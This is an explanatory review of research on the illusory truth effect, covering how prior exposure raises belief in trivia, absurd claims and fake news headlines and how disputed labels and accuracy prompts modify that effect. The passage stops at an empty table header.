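# Prior exposure and belief in fake news headlines

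## Repetition and belief in trivia and absurd statements

People tend to rate a claim they have seen before as somewhat truer than a comparable claim they have not. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. People tend to do this even when the claim is false and they first saw it for only a few seconds, without any evidence.

Psychologists first measured the effect of repetition on belief in the 1970s, using trivia. They have since found it with rumours, advertising claims and fabricated news headlines, in both five-year-olds and eighty-year-olds. Researchers disagree about whether knowing the right answer protects people from the effect, and whether some statements are so absurd that repeating them doesn't increase belief. The second question matters for fake news because much of it is far-fetched.

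### The 1977 experiment and the standard design

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The researchers chose plausible statements that few college students would know, from fields such as politics, sports and the arts. One, according to Bernstein (2005), was that the thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session and the others in only one. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7 on a seven-point scale, with increases for both true and false statements. Ratings of the others did not change.

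Most later experiments take place in a single session. In the exposure phase, participants read half of the statements while doing a task unrelated to truth, usually rating how interesting each statement is. They then do a filler task, such as answering a few questions about age and schooling. In the test phase, they rate the truth of all the statements, with the familiarized ones mixed in with novel ones. The illusory truth effect is the average truth rating of familiarized statements minus that of novel statements. The effect is weaker when participants are asked to judge truth during the exposure phase.

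The gap between familiarized and novel statements could arise because the familiarized ones happened to be more believable. Researchers therefore counterbalance the statements by splitting them into two sets and randomly assigning half of the participants to see set A in the exposure phase and the other half to see set B. If set A is half a point more believable to begin with, it adds half a point to the familiarized items in one group and half a point to the novel items in the other, and the two cancel. Earlier exposure is the only systematic difference left, so the remaining gap measures its effect.

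### How large the effect is

Experiments use different rating scales, so researchers compare their results using a standardized effect size, *d* or *g* (*g* includes a small correction for sample size). This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. If repeated statements average 3.7, new ones average 3.5 and the standard deviation is 1, then *d* = (3.7 − 3.5) / 1 = 0.2. By convention, an effect of about 0.2 is considered small.

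*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest estimate of how much repetition increases belief, *g* = 0.37, based on 182 studies with 31,184 participants. If ratings follow a bell curve, this means the average repeated statement is rated truer than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

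The estimate of 0.37 is uncertain. An earlier review found that 96% of studies on the effect reported a statistically significant result, a share high enough to suggest that null results go unpublished. Ye and colleagues also found signs of this bias, with fewer small null studies than would be expected by chance, and 0.37 is their estimate after correcting for it. They also had to fill in missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes, and the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the values they used. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any single experiment.

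### Two explanations

The older and still dominant explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person reads and understands a statement. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and readers take that ease as a sign that the sentence is true because they don't trace it to the earlier reading. Bernstein points out that Hasher and her co-authors did not explain their own result this way. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, a preprint, however, presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate overall, provided the source usually tells the truth.

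Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed an alternative theory, in which people judge a statement by the references it calls up in memory and how well these fit together. For example, when someone first reads the false statement that the capybara is the largest marsupial, they link capybaras, marsupials and size in memory. When they read it again, those links already exist and agree with the statement, so it seems true.

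The two accounts lead to different predictions. If fluency causes the effect, other things that make a sentence easier to read, such as clearer print, should also make it seem truer, and people who have learned to associate ease with falsehood should show the reverse effect. Ye and colleagues cite research that found this reversal. If linked references cause the effect, a new statement should seem truer when it shares references with earlier ones. Unkelbach and Rom found this in the fourth of their five experiments, and *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements* (Zhou and Ding, 2025) extends the finding to statements that participants could only infer from what they had read.

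A defender of fluency can reply that familiar words are also easier to read in a new sentence. But ease alone would not explain the evidence on coherence. Ye and colleagues report that other researchers argue that one statement does not make another seem truer when the two share a subject and terms but connect them in conflicting ways. The accounts can both be right, though, because a well-connected set of memories is also easier to process. Few experiments distinguish between them.

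### Knowing the right answer

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised the truth ratings of false statements even among people who knew the right answer. Researchers had long assumed that repetition sways people only when they are unsure. The team used false statements that many people can correct, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, and checked what each participant knew after the ratings. They call the effect knowledge neglect, because people have the fact in memory but fail to use it when a sentence reads smoothly.

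They then compared two models of how readers judge a statement true or false. In a knowledge-first model, readers search memory and rely on fluency only if they find nothing. In a fluency-first model, easy reading can lead directly to the answer "true", and readers consult memory only when it does not. The models' predictions differ most for well-known falsehoods. Suppose 90% of readers can recall that a statement is false, and repetition adds ten percentage points to the chance that fluency decides the answer. The share of "true" answers rises by nearly ten points under the fluency-first model, but by at most one point under the knowledge-first model, because fluency can affect only the 10% of readers who cannot recall that the statement is false. The 2015 data fit the fluency-first model better.

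Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, dispute that comparison. The knowledge-first model of 2015 had more parameters than the data could determine, and it assumed that people recall the fact that refutes a falsehood as readily as the fact that confirms a truth. Shechter and Klauer fixed both problems and refitted the two models to seven earlier data sets, but neither model clearly outperformed the other.

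They then designed an experiment to separate the knowledge-first and fluency-first models, in which 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and glaring falsehoods. Only the knowledge-first model fitted the answers well. In a second experiment, 126 German students read either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. The knowledge-first model again did better, but neither model captured the whole pattern. Repetition had as much influence after a helpful hint as after an irrelevant one, which counts against the view that knowledge prevents repetition from affecting belief.

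The behavioural finding of 2015 still holds, but its explanation is disputed. Shechter and Klauer suggest that the knowledge check was easier than the rating task because it showed participants the true and false versions together, whereas the rating task showed a falsehood alone. A person could then pass the check despite having failed to recall the fact during the rating task a few minutes earlier. If they are right, knowledge protects people only when they retrieve it.

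### Absurd statements

The first study in Pennycook, Cannon and Rand's (2018) *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* tested whether repetition affects belief in statements that are obviously true or false. Later studies in the paper showed that repetition increases belief in fake headlines. For the first study, the researchers wrote four absurd falsehoods and four obvious truths and added 20 obscure trivia statements, half of them false. Participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated how interesting half of the items were, answered 25 filler questions in about two minutes, and then rated every item from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Of the 515 people who gave complete data, the researchers kept 409. They excluded those who admitted answering at random, looking things up or skipping through the first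 part, as they had said in advance they would.

| Type of statement | Example | Familiarized | Novel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure, true | Billy the Kid's last name was Bonney | 4.12 | 3.79 | +0.33 |
| Obscure, false | Angel Falls is located in Brazil | 3.77 | 3.39 | +0.38 |
| Obvious truth | There are more than fifty stars in the universe | 5.59 | 5.66 | −0.07 |
| Absurd falsehood | The earth is a perfect square | 1.13 | 1.11 | +0.02 |

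Seeing false trivia once before raised its average rating from just below the middle of the scale (3.5) to just above it. Given a standard deviation of 0.7, the effect size was about 0.54. For absurd falsehoods, the difference was only 0.02, well within chance. Pennycook and colleagues concluded that extreme implausibility limits the effect, and that a small degree of plausibility is enough for repetition to increase belief.

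The data rule out a gain for absurd statements close to the gain for trivia, but not a small one. Going by the reported test statistic, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.03 to +0.07. Each participant also rated only two familiarized and two novel absurd statements.

Two of the three researchers, Rand and Pennycook, soon changed their minds. In 2019 they and Lisa Fazio, who had led the 2015 study, argued that repetition may raise belief equally for all statements while the rating scale hides the rise at its ends. To illustrate, each reader's private sense of how true a statement is can be represented as a number. The numbers form a bell curve across readers, and a reader answers "true" when their number passes a threshold. If repetition adds 0.4 of a standard deviation to everyone's number, the share of "true" answers goes from 50% to 66% for a statement whose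 average lies right on the threshold, but only from 0.13% to 0.47% for an absurd statement whose average lies three standard deviations below it. In 800 answers to the absurd statement, an experimenter would see about four "true" answers instead of one, even though private belief rose as much as it did for the other statement. A six-point scale reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone who moves from thinking a square earth impossible to thinking it very nearly impossible will choose 1 both times.

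The three researchers then had about 500 people judge whether 80 statements, ranging from absurd to obvious, were true. If repetition gives all statements an equal boost, the visible gain should be largest for statements that half of all answers call true, and should shrink symmetrically on either side. The gain peaked at 53%, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 59%. That result fits an equal boost, but it also fits a boost that is strongest for middling statements and fades to nothing for absurd ones, because such a boost would move the peak only a few points above 50%.

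*Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille, 2022) provides better evidence because it tested absurd statements directly. It used the 16 least believable statements from the 2019 set, including the claims that elephants run faster than cheetahs and that Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years. The study changed the usual design in two ways. Participants saw eight of the statements five times each in the exposure phase, and in the test phase they rated all 16 on a fine scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Across 232 participants, the repeated statements averaged −41.21 and the new ones −43.57, an effect of *d* = 0.28. Repetition therefore raised belief by little more than two points on a 100-point scale, and participants remained sure that the statements were false.

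Lacassagne and colleagues used five repetitions and a finer scale at the same time, so they could not tell which change made the effect visible. They also used no plausible statements, so they could not test whether repetition increases belief in those by the same amount. Only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements higher; 19% showed no difference and 28% rated them lower. The researchers suggest that some people may take familiarity as a sign of falsehood. That is possible, but with only eight ratings each for repeated and new statements, a fair number of people would rate the repeated ones lower by chance. The paper shows that this group's average difference is reliably negative, but that is little evidence for the explanation because the group included only people with negative scores.

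The first experiment of Shechter and Klauer fills part of the gap because it included glaring falsehoods. With a plain true-or-false question, a single repetition produced an effect of 0.17 for these statements, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for true statements. Repetition can thus affect even statements that almost everyone rejects, and the limit that Pennycook and colleagues drew in 2018 was too strict. It remains unsettled why the effect is smaller for glaring falsehoods. Shechter and Klauer hold that knowledge blocks the influence of repetition, whereas on the 2019 argument belief rises just as much but the answers do not show it. Their rejection of the fluency-first model does not decide between these explanations. That model predicts an undiminished gain in "true" answers, while the 2019 argument predicts an equal gain only in private belief.

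## The 2018 experiments with fake headlines

In this research, fake news means fabricated stories that their makers present as coming from a real news source. Pennycook and colleagues tested headlines from such stories in the second and third studies of their 2018 paper. They had good reason to think that repeating a headline might not affect whether people believed it.

Most fake headlines are hard to believe. In earlier work by two members of the team, participants judged a set of them accurate only 17.8% of the time. Participants in the 2015 knowledge experiments judged false trivia true about 40% of the time, even when they knew the right answer. Many psychologists expected people to rely on what they know when an error is obvious, even if the sentence is easy to read.

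A fake political headline also tends to favour one side, so roughly half of its readers have a motive to reject it. And readers might think harder about a claim involving the president than one involving the thigh bone.

### A single exposure

In Study 2, run in January and February 2017, 949 Mechanical Turk participants saw 12 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, each with a photograph and an opening line. Six were real stories from mainstream outlets, and six were fake stories found on the fact-checking site Snopes. Half of the headlines favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. Participants said whether they would consider sharing each story. For half of the participants, the fake headlines carried a tag marking them as disputed by fact-checkers. The main results combine the participants who saw the tags with those who did not.

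After about a minute of questions on age, schooling and politics, participants rated 24 headlines, 12 from the exposure phase and 12 new ones, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Fake headlines averaged 1.77 if participants had seen them before and 1.65 if they had not (*d* = 0.25). Repetition made participants slightly less dismissive of fake headlines on average, but both averages were still below 2 ("not very accurate").

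Pennycook and colleagues also reported that one exposure nearly doubled the number of people who judged the fake headlines accurate. They averaged each participant's ratings and counted an average above 2.5, the middle of the scale, as belief. By that measure, 38 of the 949 participants believed the novel fake headlines and 73 believed the familiarized ones. This was a relative increase of 92%, from 4.0% to 7.7% of all participants.

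A small shift in an average can produce a large relative change in the small share of people at the extreme. In a bell curve with the average (1.65) and standard deviation (0.48) of the ratings for novel fake headlines, about 3.8% of ratings lie above 2.5. If every rating rises by 0.12 points, that share increases by about two-thirds, to 6.4%. The actual share rose more than this, partly because ratings of the familiarized headlines were more spread out, which suggests that repetition affected some participants more than others.

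Before rating each headline, participants said whether they had seen or heard about the story before. They said yes to only 44.7% of the headlines from the exposure phase, which they had seen minutes earlier, and to 16.2% of the new ones. Among all the headlines, real and fake, that participants did not report having seen, those from the exposure phase were still rated higher, at 1.90 against 1.83. Pennycook and colleagues take this as support for the fluency explanation, which does not require the reader to remember the first encounter.

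That result is less certain than the main one. The question did not specify whether seeing a headline during the experiment counted, so some participants may have meant that they had not seen the story before that day. Dropping the headlines people remember also partly undoes the counterbalancing, because people do not forget headlines at random.

### One week later

Study 3 tested whether the effect lasts. Its 940 participants first saw eight headlines and, instead of answering the sharing question, said whether each was familiar. They then answered filler questions for about two minutes and rated 16 headlines. A week later, 566 of them returned and rated those 16 again along with eight new ones.

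The main analysis kept only headlines that participants had called unfamiliar. A headline shown as novel is not new to someone who saw the story on Facebook before the experiment, which blurs the comparison. Participants were unfamiliar with 81.2% of the fake headlines but only 49.2% of the real ones. The researchers had planned the analysis of unfamiliar headlines as a secondary one and later made it the main one. For fake headlines without a tag, the choice made little difference. The effect in the first session was 0.25 with only unfamiliar headlines and 0.24 with all of them.

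Across both tag conditions, the effect in the first session was *d* = 0.20. After a week, fake headlines averaged 1.60 if participants had never seen them, 1.66 if they had seen them once and 1.70 if twice. Of the 527 participants, 25 (4.7%) believed the new headlines on average, and 41 (7.8%) believed on average those they had seen twice.

These figures are good evidence that a brief encounter can still affect judgments a week later, but weaker evidence that each further exposure adds belief. The headlines seen twice had appeared in both phases of the first session, and those seen once only in its test phase. Participants had therefore rated the accuracy of both kinds in that session, and had given higher ratings to those seen twice. If some participants remembered their ratings and repeated them a week later, part of the gap between 1.66 and 1.70 would be carried over from the first session.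 Pennycook and colleagues describe the rise as linear, but three averages are too few to distinguish a straight line from a curve that soon flattens.

### Headlines for and against the reader's side

To test the effect of partisanship, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump if they had to pick one as president. A headline was concordant if it favoured the participant's side and discordant if it went against it. In Study 2, repetition raised ratings of both kinds of fake headline, by *d* = 0.23 for concordant and 0.15 for discordant ones. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The average ratings from participants who saw no tags show the pattern:

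| Fake headlines in Study 2, no tag | Novel | Familiarized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 1.78 | 1.93 | +0.15 |
| Discordant | 1.60 | 1.72 | +0.12 |
| Gap between them | 0.18 | 0.21 | |

The paper's example is the fake headline "BLM Thug Protests President Trump With Selfie . . . Accidentally Shoots Himself in the Face" (BLM stands for Black Lives Matter). Among Clinton supporters, 11.7% judged it accurate when it was new and 17.9% when they had seen it before. Among Trump supporters, the share rose from 18.5% to 35.5%. The gap between the two groups grew from about 7 percentage points to about 18. A single headline, picked as an illustration, cannot show that repetition generally widens the gap, and the averages in the table show little widening.

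Pennycook and colleagues concluded that motivated reasoning, which is thinking biased towards a conclusion the thinker already favours, may matter less to belief in fake news than many had argued. Their data support the narrower claim that repetition raises a headline's rating even when people have a political reason to reject it. How much politics affects belief in the first place is a separate question, and the partisan gap in the table is somewhat larger than the effect of repetition.

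The gap does not prove motivated reasoning either. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues point out in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* that people also judge new information by whether it fits what they already believe. A Clinton supporter could doubt the headline about the protester because it doesn't match what she believes about such protests, without wanting to defend her side.

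Researchers have since disagreed about whether repetition affects people on both political sides equally. In *I've said it before and I will say it again* (2020), Murray, Stanley and colleagues had 465 people rate statements by Donald Trump, some of which had appeared earlier in the experiment. Repetition raised belief equally regardless of participants' political affiliation.

Lyons (2023), in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, reanalysed a much larger data set of three national surveys from 2018, with 8,730 respondents in total. Respondents rated the accuracy of eight political headlines and, about two weeks later, of 16, including the original eight. The effect of earlier exposure was stronger for headlines that favoured the respondent's party. In Study 3 of the 2018 experiments, the effect was also larger for concordant fake headlines (0.18)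 than for discordant ones (0.12). Most likely, repetition makes headlines on both sides more believable but has a somewhat larger effect on those that favour the reader's party, and the smaller studies had too few participants to detect the difference reliably.

### Later experiments with headlines

The basic finding has held up well in replications. Smelter and Calvillo (2020), in *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines*, ran four experiments with 659 people in total and found that repetition raised the perceived accuracy of true and false headlines by similar amounts. Adding a picture also made headlines seem more accurate. Changing how clearly the headlines appeared did not have the predicted effect, which is some evidence against the fluency account.

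Participants in their repetition experiment first rated how funny the headlines were. The effect was larger than in Study 2, with a partial eta squared (the share of variation that repetition explains once other factors are set aside) of 0.20 compared with 0.09. In a second paper, *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020), Calvillo and Smelter suggest that the first task explains the difference, because deciding whether to share a story may lead people to consider whether it is true, while judging how funny it is does not. They ran two more experiments in which some participants first rated how interesting the headlines were, and found effects of 0.33 and 0.38 in those groups.

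Because these experiments and the surveys that Lyons analysed all used the same four-point accuracy scale, their results can be compared in points:

| Study | First task | Delay | Rise for fake headlines | Rise for real headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 2 | Would you share it? | About a minute | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Calvillo and Smelter, Experiment 1 | How interesting is it? | None | +0.07 | +0.22 |
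| Calvillo and Smelter, Experiment 2 | How interesting is it? | Short filler task | +0.21 | +0.15 |
| Lyons, ages 18–29 | How accurate is it? | About two weeks | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Lyons, ages 60 and over | How accurate is it? | About two weeks | +0.15 | +0.12 |

The figures for interest ratings come from only 85 and 199 people, so the differences between those two rows may be due to chance. The surveys are larger, and their respondents resemble the American population more closely. But the surveys probably understate the effect of casual exposure, because respondents judged each headline's accuracy when they first saw it, which tends to weaken the effect.

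Lyons estimates that repetition raised belief in fake headlines by about 4% of the scale among people aged 60 and over. Headlines that agreed with the respondent's politics had an advantage of about 14% of the scale. The older group was more sensitive to repetition but also more sceptical to begin with. They rated repeated fake headlines at 1.98 on average, below the 2.04 that the youngest group gave to new ones. Lyons had not planned the age comparison before the surveys, and the data cannot explain the difference between the groups. Older people may rely more on how easily a headline reads, or they may engage with politics differently.

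### Telling true headlines from false ones

Repetition also makes real headlines more believable. In Study 2, it raised their ratings from about 2.6 to 2.7, nearly the same rise as for fake ones. If a person sees true and false headlines equally often, repetition should increase belief in both and leave the difference between them about the same. That difference narrows when people see false headlines more often. Still, one exposure has a limited effect. Participants rated fake headlines they had already seen at 1.77, far below real headlines they were seeing for the first time.

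Batailler and colleagues examined this more closely by reanalysing Studies 2 and 3 with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists first developed to study how well people tell a signal from background noise. It separates a person's ability to tell real headlines from fake ones from their general readiness to call a headline real. Let *H* be the share of real headlines that a person judges real and *F* the share of fake headlines that they judge real. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. The two measures are then:

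- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response bias: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

People with a higher *d′* are better at telling real headlines from fake ones, and those with a lower *c* are more willing to call any headline real.

Suppose a person judges 60% of new real headlines and 10% of new fake ones to be real, and repetition adds six percentage points to each. The gap stays at 50 points, and *c* falls from 0.51 to 0.29. *d′* also falls, from 1.53 to 1.41, because going from 10% to 16% is a larger change in z-score than going from 60% to 66%. An equal rise in percentage points for real and fake headlines can therefore count as a loss of discrimination.

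In both studies, exposure made participants more willing to call headlines real. It also made them worse at telling real headlines from fake ones in Study 3 and in the combined data, but not reliably in Study 2. The original analysis of average ratings had found no significant difference in either study between the increases for real and fake headlines. The arithmetic in the example may partly explain why the two analyses differ, so the evidence that repetition makes people worse at telling real from fake is weaker than the evidence that it raises belief in both.

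Batailler and colleagues add that a lower *c* has two possible causes, which would produce the same answers. Participants may use a lower standard for calling a repeated headline real, or they may apply the same standard to a headline that now seems truer.

### The average across headline studies

A meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues found a smaller effect for headlines (*g* = 0.17) than for standard statements such as trivia (*g* = 0.41). The overall estimate was 0.37. An effect of 0.17 means that the average repeated headline rates higher than about 57% of new ones. The headline estimate is based on 43 effect sizes and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.34, so the effect could be close to zero or close to the overall average. The 2018 values of 0.20 and 0.25 are well within that range.

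The headline estimate, like the overall one, includes the correction for missing null results. Ye and colleagues detected the gap with a funnel plot, which sets each result against its precision, and corrected for it with a method called PEESE, which fits the line

*g* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *SE*²

where *SE* is a result's standard error, a measure of its imprecision. The value at *SE* = 0, which is *b*₀, estimates what a perfectly precise study would find. The first version of the manuscript lacked this correction. A referee asked for it, warning in the published *Peer Review File* that the estimates were likely to be too high without it.

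The correction is approximate because PEESE becomes less accurate when results vary widely between studies, as they do here. Ye and colleagues also had concerns about selective reporting in 138 of the 182 studies, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. However, studies with a low overall risk of bias did not produce significantly different effects, and Pennycook and colleagues had registered their main comparisons for both headline studies.

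Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the smaller effect with headlines. Researchers usually choose trivia that people are unsure about, whereas many headline studies use misinformation from social media without selecting for uncertainty. The look of a social media post may also make readers wary, so that they rely less on how easily it reads. Differences in the first task, the delay or the use of labels do not seem to explain the gap, which remained at 0.25 after the researchers adjusted for these and other features.

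The explanation based on uncertainty fits the rest of the evidence better. Participants rate many fake headlines near the bottom of the scale, and the 2019 argument is that a rise in belief may not show there. The fake headlines in Calvillo and Smelter's second experiment were more believable when new than those in Study 2 (2.07 against 1.65), and repetition raised their ratings by more. But their first experiment used even more believable headlines and found a smaller rise. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to present the same claims both as social media posts and as plain sentences.

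## Disputed labels and accuracy checks

A platform that cannot keep people from seeing a false headline can still label the story as disputed by fact-checkers or ask readers to consider whether it is true. Researchers have tested whether either measure, used when people first see the headline, stops repetition from later increasing their belief in it.

### Facebook's tag in the 2018 experiments

In December 2016 Facebook began adding a caution symbol and the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" to stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Pennycook and colleagues copied this tag in both of their headline studies, which they ran within two months of its launch. They randomly assigned half of the participants to see it on every fake headline in the exposure phase. Real headlines never carried it. The tag did not appear in the test phase, so participants had to remember the warning.

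An older experiment gave some reason to doubt that disputed labels would work. In 1992, Begg, Anas and Farinacci attributed statements to men and women, then told participants that all the speakers of one sex were lying. Participants still rated the liars' statements as truer than new ones. But they had to work out whether each statement came from a liar, whereas the label marked the headline itself.

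Participants in Study 2 noticed the tag. Those who saw it would consider sharing 23.9% of the fake headlines, compared with 35.2% in the group without tags. They also believed fake headlines less in the test phase, with an average rating of 1.66 versus 1.76 on the four-point scale. Ratings of real headlines were the same in both groups.

Repetition nevertheless raised belief in fake headlines by *d* = 0.23 in the group with tags and 0.26 in the group without. Combining the published averages for concordant and discordant headlines shows what this meant in points:

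| Fake headlines in Study 2 | Novel | Familiarized |
|---|---|---|
| Group without tags | 1.69 | 1.83 |
| Group with tags | 1.61 | 1.71 |

Participants gave fake headlines they had already seen with a tag about the same rating (1.71) as the group without tags gave new ones (1.69). In this sense, exposure "immediately wiped out" the benefit of the tag, as Pennycook and colleagues wrote. They compared effect sizes, which were about equal for exposure and the tag (0.20 and 0.17 in their discussion, 0.25 and 0.22 in their results section).

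The tag lowered the rating of familiarized fake headlines from 1.83 to 1.71. It therefore did not backfire, as it would have if the warning had made the claims more familiar and so led people to believe them more than they would have without it.

The tag helps compared with showing people the same story untagged, but it has no advantage over hiding the story altogether. Whether it counts as a failure therefore depends on whether the platform could hide the story or people would see it anyway. Pennycook and colleagues called for ways to keep people from seeing fake news at all.

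### Does repetition still work on tagged headlines?

The main analysis of Study 3 excluded headlines that participants already knew. Pennycook and colleagues report in a footnote that this exclusion made little difference for untagged fake headlines, but that the effect of repetition on tagged ones was significant or not depending on it.

| Effect of repetition on fake headlines (*d*) | Without tag | With tag |
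|---|---|---|
| Study 2, all headlines | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Study 3, unfamiliar headlines only | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Study 3, all headlines (as planned) | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The 0.06 was not statistically significant. In the planned analysis, which covered real and fake headlines together, repetition also had a significantly smaller effect in the group with tags than in the group without them.

Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people who already knew a story found it easier to remember the warning attached to it. The figures fit this explanation. If repetition simply had less effect on known stories, adding them back should have shrunk the effect for untagged headlines too, but that effect hardly changed. However, the tag could have influenced which headlines the analysis dropped as familiar. Participants said whether the exposure-phase headlines were familiar while the tag was in view, and answered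 the same question about novel headlines with no tag.

Tagging headlines as disputed probably weakens the effect of repetition without removing it, so the abstract of the 2018 paper overstates the results when it calls tagging "not an effective solution". The two studies had nearly equal numbers of participants, and averaging their results for all headlines gives a repetition effect of about 0.15 with the tag and 0.25 without. The tag also reduced sharing intentions in Study 2. Its effect on belief was smaller in Study 3, where it lowered the rating of familiarized fake headlines from 1.73 to 1.64 and did not reliably affect new ones.

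### Firmer wording

"Disputed" is a weak word for a story that someone made up. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared it with a blunter label in an experiment with 2,994 Mechanical Turk participants in May 2017. Most of them rated six false and three true headlines, and in some groups four of the six false headlines carried a label. The share of answers calling a false headline somewhat or very accurate was:

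- 29% with no label
- 19% with "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact"
- 16% with "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact"

The blunter label lowered ratings by a further 0.11 points on the four-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. Both labels worked about as well on headlines that suited the participant's politics as on those that did not. However, participants could see the label while rating each headline, so the experiment shows that labels reduce belief while they are visible. It does not show how much of the effect remains when people see the headline again without a label.

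Neither label measurably reduced willingness to share, whereas the tag in Study 2 did. The order of the questions may explain the difference. Clayton and colleagues asked about accuracy before asking about sharing, which could have made everyone more careful about what they would share, whether or not they saw a label.

They also tested a general message with tips for spotting false news, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. It lowered belief in false headlines only slightly (*d* = 0.08), and it also lowered belief in true ones. Labelling a particular story reduced belief in false headlines more and did not make people doubt true ones.

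### The implied truth effect

Fact-checkers can check only a small part of what people post. Readers who know that false stories get a label may take a missing label as a sign that a story has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* that a reader who reasons correctly about probabilities should draw this inference.

Suppose a reader gives a headline a probability *p* of being true before looking for a label. Fact-checkers examine a share *q* of headlines, whether true or false, and get a share *e* of their verdicts wrong. A true headline then goes unlabelled with probability 1 − *qe*, and a false one with probability 1 − *q*(1 − *e*). By Bayes' rule, the reader's belief in an unlabelled headline should be:

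*p*(1 − *qe*) / [*p*(1 − *qe*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*(1 − *e*))]

Suppose a reader gives a headline a 30% chance of being true and thinks that fact-checkers examine 20% of headlines, with a 5% error rate. A warning label then cuts belief to about 2%, and the absence of one raises it to 34%. If the reader thinks that fact-checkers examine half of headlines, the absence of a label raises belief to 44%. Readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers cover will therefore trust unlabelled stories too much. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that treating a missing label as a sign of accuracy is "actually perfectly rational".

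In one study, 5,271 Mechanical Turk participants saw 12 true and 12 false headlines. A control group saw no tags, and the other group saw a "disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. The tag modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried it, but participants who saw tags rated the untagged headlines as more accurate than the control group did.

A second experiment, with 1,568 people, measured willingness to share and used a more conspicuous "FALSE" label. The same pattern appeared. For another group, the researchers also put a "TRUE" label on some true headlines, so that a missing label could only mean nobody had checked the story. This eliminated and slightly reversed the implied truth effect, in line with the model. Far fewer people in this group thought someone had verified the unlabelled headlines.

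The effect on each headline is small. Clayton and colleagues quote an estimate from an early version of the paper, 0.03 points on the four-point scale. Their own estimates were 0.02 and 0.04, but their experiment was too small to distinguish effects of that size from zero.

A small effect can still matter when it applies to many headlines. As a rough calculation, if "Disputed" lowers belief by 0.24 points, as in Clayton and colleagues' experiment, and untagged headlines gain 0.03 points, tags reduce average belief in false headlines only when fact-checkers tag more than about one in nine of them. The true threshold could be lower, because the 0.03 comes from an experiment that tagged half of the false headlines, and readers who rarely see a tag have less reason to infer anything from its absence. Fact-checkers can also concentrate on the most widely seen stories. But the early version of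 the implied truth paper found a benefit from the tag of only 3.7 percentage points, compared with the ten that Clayton and colleagues found, and a weaker tag would need to cover more stories.

### Other signs that a claim is false

In a 2026 meta-analysis, Ye and colleagues grouped labels with other cues that experimenters gave in the exposure phase to suggest a claim was false, such as an unreliable source or feedback on whether a statement was true. On average, these cues reversed the illusory truth effect (*g* = −0.18, from 40 estimates), so that participants rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Without any cue, the effect was 0.43.

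The average hides large differences between the kinds of cue:

| Cue of falsity in the exposure phase | Effect of repetition (*g*) | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.04 | 5 |
| Doubtful wording, such as "it is unlikely that" | −0.57 | 7 |
| Unreliable source | −0.73 | 16 |
| Feedback straight after the statement | −0.91 | 2 |
| Feedback later on | −1.12 | 7 |

The estimate for labels is weak evidence about Facebook's tag. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.38, so labels might reverse the effect of repetition or leave it almost unchanged. Ye and colleagues also cite evidence that the word "disputed" has little influence on the effect, whereas an explicit "false" removes it. The other rows also rest on few estimates, and the comparison does not adjust for other differences between the experiments. Still, the results make it unlikely that repetition overrides every warning.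 People can retain the information that a claim is false if they get it in a form they notice and remember.

General warnings that some statements would be false did not reliably change the effect of prior exposure. The effect was 0.34 when the exposure phase included such a warning and 0.44 when it did not, but the difference was not significant after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments.

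### Judging accuracy at first sight

An accuracy prompt asks readers to consider or rate a claim's accuracy when they first see it. Unlike a label, it can be used on claims that no one has checked. Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, tested this approach in four experiments on false trivia. In the exposure phase, some participants rated how interesting the statements were, and others rated how true they were.

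In the first experiment, with 103 people, the falsehoods contradicted facts that many people know. Repetition raised their ratings after interest ratings (*d* = 0.33) but not after truth ratings. The later experiments added obscure facts, and the last two used a multiple-choice test to establish which facts each participant knew. In the fourth, 89 students gave their final ratings two days after the exposure phase, on a six-point scale:

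| First rating | Did the participant know the fact? | Novel | Familiarized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
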